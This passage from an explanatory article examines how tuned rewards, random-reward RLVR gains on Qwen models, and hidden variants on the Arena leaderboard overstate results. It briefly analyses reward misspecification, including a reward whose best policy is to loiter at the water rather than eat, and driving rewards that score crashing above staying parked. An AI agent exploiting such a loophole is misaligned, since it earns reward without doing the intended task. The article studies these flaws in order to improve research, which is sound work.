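| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
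| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

When tau is near zero, knowing that one reward beats another with DDQN doesn't help predict which is better with A2C. A team that picks the best of many rewards for DDQN has in effect picked one at random for A2C. With the reward $[-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]$, for example, DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger and A2C agents averaged 107. This was one of the largest gaps among the 107 rewards, so luck had probably widened it. In 30 new runs, the gap narrowed but remained very large, with averages of roughly 139,000 and 15,000 steps.

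The correlations probably overstate how much the context matters, because chance also reorders rewards. With only ten runs per reward, rankings would differ even between two batches of runs in the same context. Booth and colleagues correlated rankings only between different contexts, but their retests suggest that chance played a part. They compared the winning reward for each setting with the top three from another setting over 1,000 new runs. The winner did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but worse in the other two. At a discount factor of 0.8, the original winner averaged about 88,000, while the winner from 0.99 averaged about 107,000. The winner from 0.99 also came out slightly ahead at 0.5. These two reversals are further examples of the optimizer's curse, since the reward with the best of 5,196 noisy averages turned out not to be the best reward.

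The reward that did well at all three discount factors was $[-0.05, -0.05, 0.5, 0.5]$, which ignores thirst. Over an episode with $N$ steps without hunger it adds up to $0.55N - 10$, so it is the metric on a different scale. PPO and A2C also did best with the unaltered metric. But at the higher learning rate, the rescaled metric averaged about 54,000, while the best reward averaged 77,000.

The discount-factor results are also harder to interpret because an agent that discounts at 0.5 barely values food nine steps away, so the same four numbers amount to a different goal. The comparison between algorithms avoids this problem by keeping the discount factor at 0.99, but it covers only 107 rewards. With a sample that size, a tau of zero has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, so the data can't distinguish no agreement from weak agreement, though they make strong agreement very unlikely.

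### Why a tuned reward makes comparisons unfair

An ablation study removes one component of a method to measure how much it contributes. Suppose a team develops an algorithm with a new component and adjusts the reward until the full algorithm scores 70. The team then removes the component but keeps the reward, and the score falls to 50. The component may contribute 20 points, but the simpler algorithm might also have reached 70 if the team had tuned a reward for it. A significance test won't detect this problem, because the fall is real and will recur each time the team repeats the experiment with that reward.

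Comparisons with a rival method (a baseline) have the same flaw. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* had already warned that such comparisons tend to favour the algorithm used during tuning. The formula for the best of $k$ variants gives a rough estimate of this advantage. Suppose two algorithms are equally good on average, their rankings of rewards are unrelated, and scores vary between rewards with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a team tries five rewards on its own algorithm and keeps the best, that algorithm will on average score about $1.16 \times 5$, or 5.8 points, above its mean across rewards. The baseline has to use the same reward and on average gains nothing. A larger test doesn't reduce this advantage.

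All the measurements by Booth and colleagues come from one small grid, a limitation they acknowledge. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, ran into the same problem with a simulated humanoid robot. An existing reward produced a natural walk with PPO, but with their own algorithm, FastTD3, the robot moved its arms too abruptly for use on real hardware. They suspected that earlier developers had tuned the reward for PPO, so they retuned it for FastTD3 with stronger penalties. With the new reward, PPO was slow to train and the robot walked too slowly. Testing with either reward alone would have made one of the algorithms look worse than it is. Seo and colleagues kept the original reward for most of their other experiments, which, if anything, put their own method at a disadvantage. This is a single case, judged mostly by how the robot moved, but the researchers did not set out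 to find overfitting.

Dierkes and Hoos (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested two algorithms on four environments and found that the best hyperparameters often depend on the reward, and vice versa. Tuning both together significantly improved performance in half of the environments and gave competitive results in the rest. This supports the dependence, but also suggests that ignoring it hurts performance much more in some tasks than in others.

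Booth and colleagues propose defining the reward twice. One version defines the task and stays the same for every method, while designers can adjust the other to help a particular algorithm learn. Knox similarly advises keeping shaping in a separate function and plotting the total true and shaped rewards during training, so that a designer can see when only the shaped total rises. To compare methods fairly, a team would also have to give each one the same number of tuning attempts. Outsiders often can't redo the tuning. Of ten papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined in detail, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode.

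### Thirty experts and an hour each

The grid experiments show that overfitting is possible, but no person tuned a reward in them. Booth and colleagues therefore asked 30 experts to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could in about an hour. Seventeen were PhD students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. The study counted people as experts if they had research experience with reinforcement learning or had taken an in-depth course in it. Participants chose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, and the ten with the best agents earned a $10 bonus.

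Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and all but two tried more than one. Nearly all of them used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain metric. The software moved the food and water to new random corners each time someone trained an agent, so a participant whose second reward seemed better than the first may just have had an easier layout.

Afterwards, Booth and colleagues retrained agents with every reward the participants had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. They called a person's final reward overfit if, under any of the three algorithms, another reward that person had tried beat it by 20,000 steps without hunger, out of a million. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had submitted an overfit reward. Participant P20, for example, tried $[-0.1,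 0.1, -0.1, 1]$, which averaged 138,092 steps without hunger with DDQN, but submitted $[-5, 15, 5, 100]$, which averaged 1,031.

This criterion makes overfitting easy to find. Suppose someone tries four rewards and submits the best one for their own algorithm. If the three algorithms rank rewards independently, the chance that the same reward is also best for the other two is $(1/4)^2$, or about 6%. Without the 20,000-step threshold, about 94% of such people would count as having overfitted, even though each made the right choice for their own algorithm. The threshold lowers that percentage, but the task doesn't determine where to set it.

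The criterion also omits half of the formal definition. An overfit reward must do better than the alternative in the designer's own context, but Booth and colleagues disregarded the algorithms and settings that participants had chosen. As a result, participants who simply picked a bad reward or were misled by an easy layout also count as having overfit, and P20 may be one of them.

In an appendix, Booth and colleagues use a stricter criterion for overfitting, which compares average scores across all three algorithms. By that criterion, 11 of 24 people (46%) overfitted. The 24 seem to include the two people who tried only one reward and so could not have overfitted; excluding them would raise the figure to 50%. The choice of criterion is itself a researcher degree of freedom, and here it changes the result by about twenty percentage points. By either criterion, many participants discarded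 a reward that would have worked considerably better in another context.

### Rewards that ask for the wrong behaviour

Besides overfitting, participants often wrote rewards that didn't fully encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed the best possible policy under each final reward and scored it on the task metric. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task in at least one layout. This result is much less sensitive to the choice of threshold, because it doesn't depend on how well an algorithm happened to learn.

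Participant P23 submitted $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]$, which gives the agent 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. The agent can earn that indefinitely by standing at the water and drinking. If it goes to eat, it earns an extra 0.5 per step for about ten steps, until it gets thirsty again. It then has to walk back thirsty, earning 0.55 less per step than if it had stayed. When the food is three steps away, the agent usually reaches it before getting thirsty, and a trip gains roughly 3.6 points and loses 1.5. When the food is nine steps away, the agent reaches it in time only 39% of the time ($0.9^9$). The average gain falls to about 1.9 points and the loss rises to about 3.4, so the best policy is never to eat. During the session, P23 said that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect points at the water rather than look for food.

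Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state was, and gave the best state the highest number. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the agent learns to increase the total. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the failures. The study had no group that designed rewards another way, so we can't conclude that trial and error made these mistakes more common. But trial and error didn't catch them, perhaps because an agent trained in an easy layout behaves well despite them.

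Training conditions can also change in ways the designer never tested. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests that designers may often train the final policy for longer than the policies they used to tune the reward. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a registered test of rewards found by automated search, adding a free reset action made learning collapse, and agents did worse than those trained on the task alone.

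Published rewards contain similar mistakes. Knox reports that seven of nine reward functions checked from papers on self-driving cars gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked, because the points for progress outweighed the penalty for the crash. These rewards were for a much more complicated task than a 4×4 grid, so it is harder to dismiss the experts' errors as the result of an unfamiliar puzzle and a one-hour limit.

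Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, followed up on the experts' difficulties but not on overfitting. They showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards based on those from the earlier study and asked which would train the better agent. They determined the right answer by averaging results over three algorithms and many hyperparameter settings, so that a reward couldn't rank higher by suiting just one of them. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of participants did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of 12 sample episodes matched a domain expert's, they chose correctly 93% of the time. However, someone has to rank the episodes before the score can be calculated, and in this experiment the "expert" ranking came directly from the task metric.

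## Do gains from new rewards for language models hold up?

Booth and colleagues could compare thousands of rewards because an agent on a small grid trains quickly. Language models take much longer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models with a range of rewards, and each run took about a day on eight high-end graphics processors. Few teams can repeat such runs many times, so a published gain may rest on only a few runs. Each run also involves many choices.

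### The choices behind one result

Before training, the chat-model team decides which preference labels to collect, which to filter out, what kind of reward model to train on them and how large the length penalty $\lambda$ should be. It also decides how far the model may drift from its starting point. The usual way to limit drift is to subtract a second penalty from the reward:

$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

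Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the corresponding probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model barely changes if $\beta$ is large, but with a small $\beta$ it can move towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

After training, the team picks a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during the run. It also picks a judge, a prompt and the sampling settings, such as how randomly the model chooses its words, how long an answer may be and how many attempts each question gets. Under RLVR, the team chooses an answer checker instead of preference labels and a reward model. With either method, it also chooses the base model and the benchmark to report. Ten such choices with two options each would make 1,024 specifications.

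Shao and colleagues disclose most of their settings. They trained on a public set of mathematics problems, sampled 16 answers to each one, set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the drift penalty, and reported accuracy at the last training step, smoothed over ten steps. They say they left out the penalty because it would have complicated their analysis and other researchers had reported better results without it. But in their description of the setup, they don't say how many learning rates or batch sizes they tried before choosing the ones they used, so readers can't estimate the selection bias.

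### Training on random rewards

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a training algorithm called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

$\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and only those earn a reward, $A_i$ is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

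Shao and colleagues replaced the correct reward with worse ones. One reward went to answers that matched the model's own most common answer, right or wrong. Another went to any answer that put something in a box, as the prompt requested. A third went only to answers that matched a particular wrong solution. The most extreme was a coin toss, which gave each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half. With the coin toss, training is as likely to discourage a correct answer as to encourage it, so on average accuracy should not change.

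Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 49.4% to 70.8%. That gain of 21.4 points was smaller than the 29.1 points from correct rewards. The standard error is about 2 points, so a lucky set of questions can't explain the gain.

The exact gains depend on when they are measured. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, gave earlier figures in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, published on Interconnects in May 2025. The June paper contains results after 150 and 300 training steps.

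| Reward | Gain announced in May | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 24.6 | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Model's most common answer | 23.2 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Particular wrong answer | 21.2 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Anything in a box | 19.8 | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| Coin toss | 15.8 | 15.6 | 21.4 |

After 150 steps, the model rewarded for boxed answers scores 6.4 points higher than the model rewarded by coin toss, but after 300 steps it scores 7.6 points lower. The coin-toss reward produces 54% of the gain from correct rewards at 150 steps and 74% at 300. Shao and colleagues used the last step for every reward, which is a fair rule. A team that chose its checkpoint after seeing these curves could have supported either ranking of the boxed-answer and coin-toss rewards.

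The choice of checkpoint can matter even more. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained a version of Meta's Llama model on random rewards. In one run, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150.

Random rewards did much less for most other models. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more, including Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2. The Llama and OLMo2 models mostly did not improve or got worse with the coin-toss reward and the other uninformative ones.

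The gains also shrank on newer questions. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult American school competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after all the models' training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

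### Why would random rewards help?

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while solving a problem, although it had no way to run it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. During training on random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. The researchers also raised the model's accuracy by 15 points without any training, by making each answer begin with a sentence saying it would use Python. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama and OLMo2 models, which had no useful coding habit.

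The model's habit of writing code can't fully explain the gains. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model still gained as much on MATH-500, though less on harder benchmarks. The habit's existence also doesn't explain how random rewards could strengthen it.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of a word. GRPO stops rewarding an increase once the new probability exceeds 1.2 times the old one. A word with a probability of 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but a word at 85% would have to reach 102%, so the limit never applies to it. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to do, which for this model includes writing code. When the researchers switched clipping off, the gains were no longer reliable, although some runs still improved by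 chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also found a bias in GRPO. Under random rewards, two methods designed to avoid such biases left the model's accuracy flat, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a simple game with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the one it was initially more likely to choose.

Chen and colleagues disagree that clipping causes the gains. In their runs, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of words, and accuracy often improved without it and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weak evidence, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, while a small correction can add up over hundreds of steps if it keeps pushing in the same direction. Their training runs are better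 evidence, but results without clipping varied too much for a few runs to show whether clipping causes the gains.

A different explanation is contamination, meaning the model had seen the benchmark during its original training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, and Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the shortened questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, neither model completed any questions. Random rewards might therefore only help Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised.

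To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on them, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. This fits the contamination account, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in being long calculations whose answers often run to many decimal places. Because the model almost never got these exactly right, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, which makes it more informative than the usual pass-or-fail reward.

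In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the model. Training on uninformative rewards made the answers to MATH-500 questions more predictable to Qwen, but the text as a whole less predictable. Llama did not show this pattern. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers to a few middle layers of the network, and could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there.

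However, some of Yan and colleagues' choices depended on the results. They focused on MATH-500 and MinervaMath because accuracy on these benchmarks had changed most, and they treated questions that went from wrong to right as leaked. But in Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen could reproduce only 0.4% of MinervaMath questions. Either the model had learned that benchmark in a form the test misses, or something other than memory can produce large gains. A question can also go from wrong to right because the model formats its answer better. Yan and colleagues suggest this explanation for LiveMathBench, where much the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

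Chen and colleagues instead point to the strength of the model. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, the expected amount of useful signal that random rewards destroy is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the average loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less. But the same formula gives the total signal that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards on average destroy all of it, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

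Chen and colleagues' experiments support the idea better than their formula does. A Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model gained from random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain comparably. Shao and colleagues found that the small Qwen model did improve, but more slowly. Chen and colleagues also report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and the version trained on the stronger model's output, so memorised answers could still explain the Llama result.

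In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the model from the answers it produces. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's general training, and the other from shortly after it had moved on to more specialised material.

| Answers written by | Model in training | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run ended at |
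|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the gains. Memorised solutions can't either, because the test used newly generated problems, although the specialised material may have made this type of problem familiar. Mao and colleagues think that random training can bring out abilities that a model has but rarely uses. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random text. One run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run exceeded 23% without it.

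These results also show that a single run can be very misleading. A team that tried 16 seeds on the earlier checkpoint's answers and reported only the best run could claim a gain of 66.5 points for the later checkpoint, almost 15 times the average gain. Mao and colleagues also report averages, but they base much of their argument on the best runs.

The dispute continues. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their paper and moved the clipping explanation into the abstract, which had originally left the exact mechanism to future work. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey from October 2026, describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are compatible, since an algorithm that favours likely words could bring out memorised answers on one benchmark and a useful habit on another.

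### A model and benchmark that flatter any reward

Even without knowing the mechanism, researchers can see the problem for reward design. Suppose a team invents a reward, tries it on several models and benchmarks, and reports the 20-point gain it found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The coin-toss reward gains 21.4 points with the same model and benchmark, so the result is almost no evidence that the new reward is any good. A team that can choose the model and benchmark after seeing results can support nearly any reward. A stricter significance threshold wouldn't help, because the gain would probably recur on a second run.

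The team might not have tried other models. Shao and colleagues describe Qwen as the default choice for open research on RLVR, and Lambert adds in an Interconnects post that Qwen models show the largest gains on this kind of test. If researchers adopt a model because earlier methods worked well on it, the field as a whole has selected a favourable specification, even though each team runs only one.

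A simple remedy is to use random rewards as a control, much as drug trials use a placebo. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this, along with tests on several model families. With this control, the relevant gain from correct rewards on MATH-500 is their 7.7-point lead over random rewards, not the full 29.1 points. Because random-reward runs vary so much, a team would need several of them to estimate the baseline well. It could also keep some newer benchmarks out of development, as the Tulu 3 team did with part of its evaluations.

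Shao and colleagues tested two published methods on more models. One trains a model on its own majority answers to the test questions, and the other trains it on a single worked example. Both produced large gains on Qwen models but often none on other models. Because of the cost, they did not search extensively for better settings when applying the first method to each new model. For the second, they used the same worked example on every model, although a different one might have suited some models better. Some of the failures may therefore come from these choices. The results show that the methods don't transfer easily, but they don't rule out that the methods could work on other models.

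### How good was the model before training?

A gain also depends on the starting score, which a poor test set-up can make too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the reported accuracy before training was well below the accuracy found by the model's developer or in standardised tests. In several, the reported accuracy after training was lower than the untrained model's accuracy under a better test set-up.

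Shao and colleagues reported a starting accuracy of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Chandak and colleagues cite 64.3%. Two other research groups had measured 63.6% and 64.8%. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), who reported the 64.8% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, concluded that many recent findings in this area may be too optimistic and don't hold up under careful re-evaluation. They found that results were surprisingly sensitive to details such as prompt format, random seed, sampling settings and even hardware. Small benchmarks make this worse, since with 30 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 9 points.

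Shao and colleagues responded in a post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. They reported that their conclusions held across several prompts, and that the untrained model was extremely sensitive to the prompt. Meaningless placeholder text, used as the prompt, raised its accuracy by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt and beat every sensible prompt they compared it with.

The choice of starting score changes the apparent gain a great deal:

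| How the untrained model was tested | Accuracy | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 49.4% | 21.4 points | 29.1 points |
| Set-up of Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.3% | 6.5 points | 14.2 points |
| Answer must begin by announcing Python | 64.4% | 6.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 2.0 points | 9.7 points |

The trained models' scores of 70.8% and 78.5% come from the default prompt, so they are comparable only with the top row. With a better prompt, the trained models might also have scored higher. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, objected that a better set-up could add 15 points to every score and leave the gain intact. The critics agreed that someone should retest all the models in the same way, but said that as far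 as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. They narrowed their claim to asking whether the training improves reasoning, if different test settings alone can raise accuracy this much. The commenter concluded that the original papers offered too little evidence to be confident in their claims, not that the claims were probably false. This seems right for the papers that never tested both versions of a model under the same good settings.

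Wu and colleagues identified one likely cause of the low scores. Alibaba had not trained the base model on the chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model, and adding the template greatly lowered the model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

The choices made in a re-evaluation can make a method look worse than it is. When Shao and colleagues repeated the single-example method, they left out a term in the training objective that encourages varied output, to keep their experiments consistent. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% on MATH-500, while the original team's released model scored 71.2% when they tested it. They suggest that the missing term may account for much of the difference. The published gain held up in this retest, but they could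 confirm it only because the original model was available.

Lambert accepts that much of the small-scale open work on RLVR is partly about formatting, but he doesn't think this invalidates the experiments. He argued in 2025 that academic projects used far less computing power than the leading companies, and that larger runs could teach models new behaviour instead of bringing out old habits. Even the small experiments provide some evidence that correct rewards can do more than bring out old habits. On the newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, and random rewards never produced a comparable improvement.

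## What happens when many models are tested and the best score is reported?

A public leaderboard ranks many developers' models on the same test, so a developer can't swap in a benchmark that favors its own model. But the developer still decides which model to enter, and may have scored many candidates first. The leaderboard's operators also make choices, including how to calculate the score.

### How Arena turns votes into a score

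Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023 and became the best-known ranking of chat models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them or for a tie. Counting wins would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents, so the operators use the Bradley–Terry formula. Reward models use the same formula with a score for each answer, but here each model $m$ has a strength $\beta_m$. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. It can compare two models that were never paired, as long as shared opponents link them. The operators convert the strengths to points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads by 100 points wins about 64% of votes, and a model that leads by 10 points wins about 51%.

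The regression assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how people judge each model. That assumption fails if a developer enters several variants, waits for their scores and publishes only the highest, because a variant with lucky votes is more likely to score highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the published variant then has a higher expected score than a single entry would. Part of the difference is the best-of-$k$ excess calculated earlier.

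Testing on Arena does little to reduce this excess. On an ordinary benchmark, variants answer the same questions, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together, but on Arena they mostly get different prompts and voters. Yang and Chen fitted scores to 135,632 public votes and found that the errors in those scores had correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for five pairs of models, each pair from one developer. If that is typical, 27 hidden variants count as nearly 27 independent tries.

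### Meta's 27 variants

Singh and colleagues scraped about 5,800 Arena votes between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. They found 27 from Meta, in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. Academic laboratories had none. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't tell how much Meta gained from choosing among its variants.

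The Llama 4 model that Meta entered on Arena's public leaderboard caused a separate dispute. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the openly available version to Arena and changed their policy.

Singh and colleagues submitted models of their own to measure the benefit of multiple entries. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They entered two copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

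LMArena objected in its published reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. They do, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. But a developer who can choose which score to publish would choose the higher one, 1,069. If the margins of about 20 points are the usual 95% intervals, picking the better of two identical copies raises the reported score by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger models is a little over two standard errors, so at least some of it is probably a real difference in how much voters like them.

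### How large is the bias?

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their preprint gives conflicting results. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for twenty in the main text. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticises the simulation for drawing scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, since that width determines the result. The simulation also combines luck with real differences between variants, and the operators think a benchmark should help developers find their best model. In the operators' own simulation, which used Arena data and identical variants, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points when each had 3,000 votes.

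A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the current policy, requires only 1,000 votes for a score. At that minimum, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points too high. A model with a 22-point lead wins only about 53% of votes, but that lead could still move it up several places, because four models scored between the identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

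Votes from new users reduce the bias but don't eliminate it, contrary to another of the operators' arguments, because only the new votes are free of it. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the excess remains, or about 7 of the 11 points.

In their reply, the operators promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), they introduced a "preliminary" tag for every released model that had first run anonymously. The tag shows readers that the score may change, and it stays until the model has "enough fresh votes". Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. The April 2026 policy still lets developers test several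 variants, as capacity allows, and sets no maximum. Arena reports the private results only to the developer, and readers still can't see how many variants the developer tried.

### Who gets the data?

Private testing also gives developers data. Arena sends users' prompts to the models, so a developer with more variants collects more prompts. Singh and colleagues raised their own share of prompts from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Arena's operators reply that any developer may submit variants, that larger laboratories make more models, and that Arena shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

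To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained the same small model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with responses scored by an AI judge. The win rate against one of Meta's Llama models rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU didn't improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

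The operators object that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the estimate. But unlike a lucky score, the advantage from training on Arena prompts should carry over to next month's prompts, so new votes would confirm the model's lead without showing whether it is better at anything else.

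### Are neighbouring ranks different at all?

Yang and Chen audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable models by their average accuracy on six fixed benchmarks. The audit covered 395 models and 28,659 questions. For each of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking, they tested whether the higher one was significantly better. They treated the questions as a random sample and at first assumed that there were no hidden variants.

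Three of the 394 leads passed. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what a one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires. Yang and Chen then assumed that each winner was the best of 27 variants whose scores correlated at 0.56 or more. Under that assumption, their main method rejected two of the three leads and couldn't handle the third, which a cruder correction still supported. On a later version of the leaderboard, one lead among the top five passed under every correction they tried.

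The audit can't show whether developers hid variants. The 391 leads failed before the calculation accounted for selection, and they would have failed even if every developer had trained only one model. The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena, not from this leaderboard. The leaderboard's public records do show that repeated entry was common, since organisations submitted six models on average and 3% submitted at least 27. But those submissions were public, and an organisation's submissions aren't necessarily variants of the same model.

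The results show only that the test can't distinguish neighbouring models, not that the models are equally good. With 395 models on one list, most neighbours will be close, but small gaps add up, so the test may well distinguish models that are fifty places apart. Announcements that a model had moved up one place on this leaderboard almost never meant anything. Hidden selection matters most for the few leads that are large enough to look convincing. Arena now uses the confidence intervals to report a range of possible ranks for each model, as its post on the *ranking method* explains.

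### Did years of reuse wear out older tests?

Researchers worried about reused test sets long before language models, because teams had compared image classifiers on the same public images for years and could keep whatever worked on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two standard collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers did worse on the new images but ranked in almost the same order. If the progress had come from fitting the old test sets, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, and they did not. The researchers thought the scores more likely fell because the new images were slightly harder.

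*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking uses another part. Across many competitions, the two scores mostly agreed, with little sign of serious overfitting.

One reason is that the models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues argued in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing the best score inflates it less by chance. A high correlation $\rho$ has this effect in the formula for the best of $k$ variants. Another reason is that many of the improvements were large compared with the noise in the test.

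### Does this hold for language models?

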